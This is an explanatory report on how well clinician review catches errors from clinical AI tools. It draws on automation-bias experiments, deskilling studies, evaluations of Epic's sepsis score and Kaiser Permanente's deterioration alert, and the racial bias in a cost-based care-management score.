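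In a more recent study, Taib and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten NHS breast-screening readers as they examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed and so did not prompt, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI.

The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but it is the closest of these experiments to the case of a deterioration alarm that does not go off. Readers found fewer cancers in the same images when they could see where the AI had and had not placed marks, which undermines the assumption that usual care continues for everyone.

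AI support can nevertheless benefit screening as a whole. A Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. This is compatible with Taib's result, because if the AI helps readers find many cancers and misses few, the gain can outweigh the loss on the ones it misses.

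A tool with evidence like this can be safe enough to use even if clinicians miss many of its errors, because the patient outcomes measured in the trial already include the effects of those errors. When a tool has no such trial and an assessor rates it as low-risk because clinicians will review its output, that rating depends entirely on how often they catch its errors.

### What makes an error easier to catch

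Experience helped in Dratsch's experiment, and the review of medical education also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong outputs. In the intensive care simulation, junior doctors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and senior doctors 83%, a small difference that could easily be chance. The juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and the seniors in 28%. Counting those requests, both groups stopped or escalated more than 90% of unsafe recommendations. A hospital with many junior staff may be able to make up for their inexperience if they can reach a senior colleague at night.

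There is less evidence on time pressure. In the pathology experiment, wrong advice overturned correct judgements about equally often whether or not the experts were short of time, but their estimates were less accurate under time pressure. The researchers had too little data for a formal test. None of the other experiments reproduced a busy shift. Qazi's doctors had more than twelve minutes for each vignette, which is longer than doctors in many clinics have for each patient.

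Many people recommend that clinicians form a judgement before they look at the advice, so that they have something to compare it with. This is not enough on its own. The doctors in Chanda's study committed to an answer first and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, some doctors received the AI's opinion at the start and others received it as a second opinion. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources. That result describes average performance and does not establish that judging first helps doctors catch more wrong advice. Judging first is also not possible with every tool, because an alarm often arrives before the doctor has thought about the patient.

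Ease of checking seems to matter most. The review of medical education reports that people defer more to an AI output as it becomes harder to verify independently. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that this is because a radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot, while checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This would help explain why intensive care doctors stopped most of the extreme doses while skin specialists accepted many plausible wrong answers, although the two studies differed in many other ways.

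Clinicians can also reject correct advice. In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, those without it had a median of 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why access helped doctors so little, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. A campaign to make staff more sceptical could therefore lead them to catch more wrong advice but also reject more correct advice, leaving patients worse off overall.

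Doctors can over-rely on human advice too. Gaube and colleagues found in 2021 that the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so labelling a recommendation as AI-generated is unlikely to be much of a safeguard.

### Whether explanations make review effective

The visible reasons that Joseph's council and US law ask for are a safeguard only if clinicians can use them to spot bad advice.

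In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether 457 clinicians would catch wrong advice from an AI model as they reviewed six vignettes. *Artificial Intelligence in Relation to Accurate Information and Tasks in Gynecologic Oncology* reports that the clinicians were randomly assigned to see the model's explanations or not. Some of the models were deliberately biased. These made the clinicians less accurate, and the explanations did not reliably prevent this. Festor and colleagues reach the same conclusion from earlier vignette experiments, in which explanations did not help doctors identify biased models.

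Later experiments have compared kinds of explanation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, while the other two formats did not clearly improve accuracy.

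Spitzer and colleagues conclude that showing the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct errors. Their figures for wrong diagnoses give weaker support to this.

| What the radiologist saw | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |

Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with no explanation, so the better results with step-by-step reasoning may have come largely from accepting more of the correct advice. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. The step-by-step format still did better in an analysis that adjusted for this, but it had no significant advantage in the cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong. Radiologists handled wrong diagnoses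 worst with the ranked list, even though it showed them four alternatives. The catch rate with step-by-step reasoning was at most 70%, because radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis did not necessarily find the right one.

Sources can mislead in a similar way. When the doctors in Chanda's study had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought none of the excerpts supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. No source could have supported a wrong answer, but an excerpt about the right disease or drug may have seemed to. These doctors were reading and judging the evidence, as an assessor hopes a reviewer will. The numbers are small. The researchers also did not vary the excerpts experimentally, so the questions with convincing excerpts may have been harder.

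*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* examined doctors' diagnoses of rare blood diseases. When the model's answer was biased, the doctors' second attempt was often the same as their first or worse, and showing them the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not reduce the effect. The doctors tended to rate these answers neutrally or negatively. Some apparently sensed a problem but could not correct it.

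In the intensive care simulation, eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. The doctors looked more at the AI screen when the dose was unsafe, but they did not look more at the explanations or go back to the chart or monitor more often. They seem to have recognised an extreme dose from their own knowledge.

A warning from outside the model may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors. The trial tested the two cues together, so either one might account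 for the gain.

A traffic light shows a busy doctor which cases deserve a second look, whereas an explanation attached to every case does not. But the light is also an AI output, and a green light beside a wrong recommendation could be worse than no light. A hazard log should list it as a separate control with its own error rate.

### Applying the results to a ward

Participants in these experiments knew they were in a study, and no patient could come to harm. Most were volunteers, who may be more interested in AI than their colleagues. Those in Chanda's study were told not to consult anyone or look anything up, whereas a doctor on a ward can repeat a blood test, ask a colleague or re-examine the patient an hour later. Clinicians could therefore catch a higher share of wrong advice in practice.

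They could also be lower. The advice was wrong in half of the cases given to Qazi's second group, a third of those in the simulation and 30% of Dratsch's main set. Sánchez warns that with error rates this high, the mammogram results can't show how large the effect is in practice. People who meet an error every few cases have much more reason to become suspicious than a nurse whose tool has been right for three weeks.

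Better models will also change the results. CORA used a fairly small model that a clinic could run on its own computers. When GPT-5 replaced that model, CORA answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly. Clinicians would see fewer errors, but the remaining ones might be subtler, so clinicians could catch a smaller share of them.

A hospital can still use the experiments to check whether its own assumed catch rate is plausible. The deterioration tool in the English example produced 200 wrong outputs a year. Staff would miss 34 of them at the simulation's catch rate of 83%, and 132 at the 34% from Chanda's study. An assessor who assumes that staff will catch 95%, and so miss only 10, is assuming a higher rate than any group of participants achieved.

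### Whether skill fades with long use

Clinicians' ability to work without a tool might decline as they get used to it, so a catch rate measured at launch would overstate how often they catch wrong advice later. The evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, because a change in the patients or the season could also explain it.

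A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The figures show how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
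|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse afterwards than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI stayed steady, but they note that ordinary learning over that time could hide a loss of skill.

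The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. Budzyń's doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas Pedersen's had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might disappear once doctors stop using AI. The two teams also used different measures. In an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, the AI mainly helped doctors find small adenomas, many of them 5 mm or less. The Norwegian measure leaves out growths under 5 mm, so it could miss a decline in finding them. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, in one case only 14.

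A temporary loss of skill would still matter for a risk assessment, because staff are in the habit of using the tool when it misses a patient or breaks down, and the patient then depends on their skill. All three studies measured how well doctors find growths without AI, which is not quite the same as how well they notice when an AI is wrong. To learn whether staff are getting worse at noticing errors, a hospital would have to repeat its test with wrong outputs after they have used the tool for a year or two.

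## Two hospital warning systems: Epic's sepsis score and Kaiser Permanente's deterioration alert

The experiments tested how doctors respond when shown wrong advice. On a hospital ward, safety also depends on which patients a tool flags, how many of its alerts are false and who has time to respond. Two American warning systems have been in use long enough for researchers to measure these things. One is a sepsis score from Epic, the patient-records company. The other is the Advance Alert Monitor, which Kaiser Permanente, a health system that mainly treats its own insurance members, developed for its 21 hospitals in Northern California.

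Both tools run inside Epic's records software, estimate the chance that an adult in hospital will become seriously ill, and leave every decision to staff. An assessor who considered only whether a clinician makes the decisions would have to give them the same rating.

### How the sepsis score worked and spread

Epic released the first version of its sepsis score in 2018. It used logistic regression, a method that weights each fact about a patient, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. The score ranged from 0 to 100, and the software updated it every 15 to 20 minutes. When a patient's score reached a threshold, staff could receive an alert. Each hospital chose its own threshold, and Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8.

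The score spread to hundreds of US hospitals, although FDA guidance now counts sepsis alerts as medical devices. Hospitals had good reason to want it, because early treatment saves lives but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The same article reports that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use Epic's software. Many hospitals could therefore adopt the score without buying a new system.

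### The 2021 test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the score against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and they developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

The researchers measured how well the score separated patients with sepsis from the others, using a statistic called the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect tool has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63 at Michigan.

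At a threshold of 6, the tool flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. The flagged stays included 843 with sepsis, and an alert was most likely to help in the 183 of those where the patient had not received antibiotics in time.

This averages about 22 newly flagged stays a day over the study period. Fewer than three of them involved sepsis, and treatment was late in roughly one case every other day. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

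Epic responded that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But Michigan's threshold was within Epic's suggested range and already missed 67% of cases, and a higher one would have missed more. Changing the threshold also could not have improved the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

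Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis. He told the University of Michigan that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. In Singh's view, Epic had therefore built a model to predict the sepsis clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

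### Alerts that followed the doctor's suspicion

Suppose a doctor sees a feverish woman at 2:00, suspects sepsis, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders go into her record, her score rises, and an alert appears at 2:20. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 3:00. The doctor learns nothing from the alert, but a standard evaluation would count it as a successful early warning.

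Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the score's accuracy came from cases like this. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected) as the first sign that clinicians had acted, then recalculated the results without the scores that came after it.

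| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the score does no better than chance. Part of the decline occurs because a record contains less information early in a stay. The AUC of a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but the AUC of Epic's score fell further. The signs of clinical action are also imperfect, since a doctor may order a lactate test without suspecting sepsis. When the researchers excluded only scores that came after an order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUC of Epic's score was still poor, at 0.55.

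University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) presents this finding for a general audience. The finding complicates risk assessment because a hospital that relies on clinical review assumes that the tool and the clinician can catch each other's mistakes, which works best if they tend to make different ones. Epic's first score depended partly on what clinicians had already done, so it was weakest for patients whose sepsis nobody had yet suspected. A doctor might also take the alert as independent support for a diagnosis when it partly reflected the doctor's own orders.

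Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published evidence that it helped patients. This could be true even if the Michigan figures are right, because an alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion may still remind a busy team to give antibiotics. But the evidence is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics sooner when a hospital used the score.

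### The revised score

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis score in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, and released it in 2022. The new version combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the original.

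Those counts come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the largest evaluation of the new version so far. The study covers 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems, all of which had retrained the model locally. The new version did better than the old one at every site. The table shows its results, with each site's threshold set to flag 60% of sepsis cases.

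| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed to flag 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Typical warning before clinicians acted (hours) | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Sepsis cases left out because they began before a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version also depends less on clinicians' suspicions, though studies disagree about how much less. Moving the cut-off for scores from the onset of sepsis to the first sign of clinical action lowered the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.03 at these four sites. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found a larger effect at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern US. Excluding scores after the first lactate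 order reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75, but excluding those after culture or antibiotic orders made no difference.

The overall AUC of 0.89 also overstates how well the model would perform on a ward. About two-thirds of the patients in Dutta's study went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those had sepsis, so the model could easily rank most of them as low-risk. Among the patients admitted to hospital, the AUC was 0.75.

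Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives. At Mass General Brigham, staff could not see the scores, and Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to detect an effect on deaths.

### Patients with no alert

In the 1,709 cases missed at Michigan, clinicians had no advice to overrule, so those patients depended on staff noticing the illness without the tool's help.

In the 2024 study, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment in 94% of sepsis cases, usually before the patient met the formal criteria. Staff may therefore still catch a case that the tool misses. The danger is that they become less watchful because they expect an alert, as the mammogram readers seem to have done when the AI did not mark a cancer. The Michigan studies did not measure whether this happened on the wards.

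Epic advises against relying on the revised score during a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, a limit that staff could easily overlook. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so the researchers excluded them. If the tool flagged 60% of the rest, it gave a usable warning in about 42% of all cases. Many of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill on arrival that they did not need an alert. But a nurse who sees no alert should know whether the patient has a low score or no reliable score.

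The studies may also undercount missed cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If a man on a surgical ward died of sepsis that nobody recognised, and nobody took a culture, the studies would count him as not having sepsis and the missing alert as correct. A hospital that wants to find such patients has to read the notes of people who died or went to intensive care unexpectedly.

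The number of sepsis cases depends on the definition used, even when counting only recognised cases. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 visits and stays and found 5,832 cases with one, 3,881 with another and 2,366 with the third. A supplier's claim about how many cases its tool misses is hard to interpret unless the supplier also gives its definition.

### When most alerts are false

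Even a fairly accurate tool produces many false alerts if the condition is rare. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 visits and stays at three Boston-area hospitals where Epic's revised score ran without staff seeing it. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of these visits and stays. When the researchers counted each stay once, the tool gave six false alerts for every true one.

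They then assessed the score hour by hour, checking whether sepsis developed within the next eight hours. By this measure there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The second figure is closer to what a nurse would experience, because the same patient can trigger alerts repeatedly. It is also a strict test, since an alert ten hours before sepsis counts as false. The hospitals had not retrained the model on their own patients. Doing so might have improved both figures.

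Hospitals often let staff mute a patient's alerts for a few hours, and Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this to reduce the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. If a false alert at 8 a.m. triggered the mute, staff would get no new warning until 4 p.m., even if the patient began to deteriorate at noon. A hospital that allows muting should record it in the hazard log as a possible cause of missed cases.

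Raising the threshold generally reduces false alerts but misses more cases. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold that caught 82% of sepsis cases was wrong about 89% of the patients it flagged.

Frequent alerts can cause alert fatigue. Bedoya and colleagues studied an automated version of the National Early Warning Score, a standard score based on vital signs, and found no change in deaths or admissions to intensive care. The number of alerts frustrated clinicians, and ward nurses largely ignored the score.

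### Kaiser Permanente's alert and the staff behind it

Kaiser Permanente planned its system around this problem. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describe the route from the score to the patient:

1. Every hour, the software estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care.
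2. If the risk over the next 12 hours reaches 8%, a specially trained nurse at a remote site reviews the patient's chart.
3. The remote nurse contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who carries out a structured assessment and calls the patient's doctor.
4. The doctor can start a rescue protocol, which may include a move to intensive care, or request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both.
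5. The remote nurse continues to follow the patient and checks that staff meet the programme's standards.

Ward staff do not see the score. Clinicians at the two pilot hospitals could see scores on a dashboard updated every six hours, but Kaiser Permanente switched to hourly monitoring by remote nurses for the wider programme. Kaiser Permanente (2020) says this spares bedside staff unnecessary interruptions. The rapid-response nurses are on duty day and night and have no regular patients, so they do not have to leave one patient to assess another.

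The threshold produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients, so a hospital with 210 ward patients can expect about six, few enough for a nurse to study each chart carefully. The 12-hour window means nobody has to respond within minutes.

Because Kaiser Permanente's tool sends a limited number of alerts, it misses many patients. It identifies 49% of those who deteriorate, while Epic's first score caught 33% of sepsis cases at Michigan. These figures do not show which model is better because they concern different conditions, but both are too low for a hospital to rely on either tool alone.

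Kaiser Permanente's programme stands out because it specified how staff review alerts. An assessor can find out who looks at each alert, what they check, whom they call and whether someone is on duty overnight. Other hospitals could have a similar team review the alerts from Epic's score. To that extent, Epic was right that results depend on the workflow as well as the model.

### Whether the programme saved lives

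Kaiser Permanente introduced the system at 19 hospitals, a few at a time, between August 2016 and early 2019. Escobar and colleagues could therefore compare two groups: patients who reached the threshold at hospitals with the programme, and patients who would have reached it at hospitals still waiting or in the year before the first launch. The software calculated the second group's scores afterwards, so no alert had affected their care.

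Of 548,838 hospital stays, 43,949 included a score above the threshold. Within 30 days, 15.8% of patients in the programme had died, compared with 20.4% of the comparison patients. After the researchers adjusted for age, illness, long-term trends and other differences, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (plausible range 10% to 22%). They estimated that it prevented about three deaths per 1,000 eligible patients.

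They also looked for harm among patients who never reached the threshold, because a nurse who attends to one patient has less time for the others. These patients were no more likely to die after the programme started. This is only partly reassuring about the missed cases, because most of the group were never going to deteriorate, and a small number of extra deaths among those who did would be hard to detect.

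The researchers did not assign patients to the programme at random. Only the first three hospitals started in a random order, and practical considerations determined the order for the rest. The researchers could not see exactly what clinicians did after an alert. They also found no clear changes in treatment or in the monitoring of vital signs that would explain the lower death rate, and they accept that a broader change in the hospitals' culture might have caused it. An earlier, much smaller randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues found that alerts shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths or admissions to intensive care.

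The result came from the whole programme, including its nurses, training and protocols, so a hospital that installed only the score could not expect the same benefit. Smaller organisations may also struggle to copy the programme, because Kaiser Permanente shared the cost of its remote nurses among 21 hospitals.

Even so, few AI tools have evidence this good. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only three of the 1,357 had a study that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Lunde may have overlooked studies that did not name the device clearly, but only a large number of missed studies would change this conclusion.

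### Checking a tool before and after launch

Approval seldom establishes whether a tool helps, so much of the checking is left to the hospital. The four-site table shows why this has to include local validation. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have flagged far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the performance of the score's first version also varied, and was worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

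Mass General Brigham's evaluation is a good example of how to test a tool before clinicians use it. Its team retrained Epic's revised sepsis score on about 250,000 local visits and stays, then ran it for five and a half months without showing clinicians the results. The team checked the data extraction against 35 patient records and tracked the score's accuracy weekly. No patient's care depended on the tool during the test, so the hospitals could still have decided not to use it.

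Dutta and colleagues used the weekly figures to check for drift, a change in a tool's accuracy as patients, records or clinical practice change. They found none over five and a half months, which is a short time. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review from October 2026, mentions a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose AUC varied between 0.66 and 0.74 over 19 weeks of use.

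Accuracy is harder to measure once staff can see the alerts. An alert might lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient who turns out to have a mild infection. Those orders could help the patient meet the study definition of sepsis, and the alert would then count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, although sepsis rates did not rise after the new version went live. A correct deterioration alert, by contrast, can look false if a nurse responds early and the patient recovers on the ward.

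It can also take days or weeks to establish who had sepsis. *Validation is not enough*, a July 2026 study of how clinical AI deteriorates after launch, lists signals that a hospital can follow in the meantime, including missing data, delayed results, the number of alerts, and how quickly staff acknowledge and act on them. A sudden drop in alerts could reveal a broken data connection the same day. A gradual rise in staff response times could be an early sign of alert fatigue.

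Many hospitals do not track such signals. According to the October 2026 review, 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their tools after introducing them in 2024, and most of those did not check continuously for drift.

Clinicians' part in this monitoring is poorly documented. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight disappears when the software goes live, but the evidence does not establish this. The sample is small, and hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies did not describe. Still, a hospital that relies on clinicians to catch a tool's errors should be able to name the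 people who do it, as Kaiser Permanente does briefly in its published account.

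## A US score for choosing patients for extra care

Sepsis and deterioration alerts concern patients who could die within hours, but health services also use risk scores for slower decisions, such as who should get extra help over the coming year. Mistakes in those decisions are harder to notice, because a patient who misses out still receives ordinary care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that a widely used score of this kind understated the needs of Black patients. They also checked how much of the error doctors had corrected, so their study tests clinician review on real patients.

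### How patients got a place

A large academic hospital in the US used the score to help choose patients for its "high-risk care management" programme. These programmes give people with complex illnesses a team of dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. They are expensive, so places are limited. The researchers did not name the software, but press reports identified it as a product of Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. US organisations apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates.

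The software calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It did not use race. Two cut-off scores determined what happened to each patient next. The last row of the table follows Obermeyer's description in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*.

| Score | What happened |
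|---|---|
| Above the 97th percentile | The system automatically identified the patient for enrolment |
| 55th to 97th percentile | The patient's primary care doctor received information from records and claims, and considered whether the patient would benefit |
| Below the 55th percentile | Nobody considered the patient for the programme |

Patients who were automatically identified were not guaranteed a place. Although 3% of the sample scored above the upper cut-off, only 1.3% were enrolled. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, enrolment largely reflected how doctors responded to the scores, along with administrative rules on things like nursing home residence and continuous insurance.

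### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Medical databases don't record need directly, so the developer trained the software to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Spending was a proxy target, a measurable quantity that a model predicts in place of what its users care about.

The choice seemed reasonable, since sick people generally cost more to treat and the programme was partly meant to save money. But *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) points out that patients with similar needs will probably have different costs if their access to care differs.

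The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had less specialist care and inpatient surgery, but more emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers suggest possible reasons including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, discrimination, and mistrust of the health system. Low costs could therefore mean that a patient had gone without care.

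At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Yet the score predicted spending almost equally well for both groups, so a hospital that tested the software only against spending would have found very little wrong. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

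The researchers then simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A working tool would probably achieve less than the simulation, which used the illnesses that patients turned out to have and only replaced White patients with Black ones. No tool can know in advance which illnesses patients will have. The change was smaller when the researchers trained new models on different targets, but the Black share of the top 3% still nearly doubled, from 14.1% when the model predicted total cost to 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

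### How much the doctors corrected

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of clinician review by comparing the patients who enrolled with those whom four simulated selection methods would have chosen for the same number of places.

| How the places were filled | Share of enrolled patients who were Black | Enrolled patients' share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, after doctors' decisions | 19.2% | 3.3% |
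| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The most useful comparison is the second row, which keeps the actual number of enrolled patients at each level of the score but picks them by lottery. Doctors' decisions and the administrative rules together raised the share of Black patients by 0.9 percentage points over the lottery, a difference that was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have raised it by 8.6 points. On that comparison, the doctors corrected about a tenth of the bias. Measured from the highest-cost rule to the worst-health rule, they corrected about a sixth.

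The last column is also discouraging because the patients who enrolled had no more chronic conditions than patients chosen by the lottery would have had, even though doctors had information about each referred patient.

This does not prove that the doctors judged badly, because they may have considered things that a count of illnesses leaves out, such as whether a patient had help at home or wanted to join. The simulations also could not reproduce all the administrative rules, so the figures reflect the whole enrolment process, not just the doctors' judgement. But a hospital that lists "a doctor decides" as a control is relying on that whole process. This comparison covers ordinary decisions about real patients, unlike the experiments in which researchers planted biased advice.

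### What one doctor can see

A doctor might receive the name of a 58-year-old Black woman with diabetes, high blood pressure and a score at the 70th percentile. Her diagnoses are correct and her predicted cost is realistic. The doctor might reasonably decide that she is managing well enough without the programme. Her record doesn't show that White patients with the same score are, on average, healthier than she is.

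A doctor who compared several patients would probably not see the pattern either, because patients with the same score vary so much. The typical difference between two group averages that chance alone would produce is:

spread between patients × √(1 ÷ patients in group A + 1 ÷ patients in group B)

Suppose the number of illnesses per patient has a standard deviation of two within each group, and the true gap between the groups is one illness. If a doctor has five Black patients and 20 White patients with similar scores, chance alone typically produces a difference of one illness, as large as the gap itself. With 500 Black patients and 2,000 White patients, that chance difference falls to about 0.1, and the gap is unmistakable. A doctor's normal list of patients is too small to show the gap reliably, but an analyst can find it in the hospital's records.

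Training might help a little. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 framework, suggests that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect past under-treatment. A doctor who did know could look more closely at the Black patients on the referral list, but would still have to guess how much to adjust each patient's score. The doctor also could not help patients below the 55th percentile, because the system never put them on the list.

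The same doctor might be very good at spotting other errors, such as a diagnosis that belongs in someone else's record. "Doctor reviews each referral" is therefore a plausible control to list in a hazard log for errors about individual patients, but not for errors about whole groups.

### Why it could have passed as low-risk

An assessor could have made a reasonable case for a low risk rating. The software did not withhold treatment from anyone, the programme added to usual care, and a doctor had a say in enrolment. The software also predicted spending accurately and did not use race as an input.

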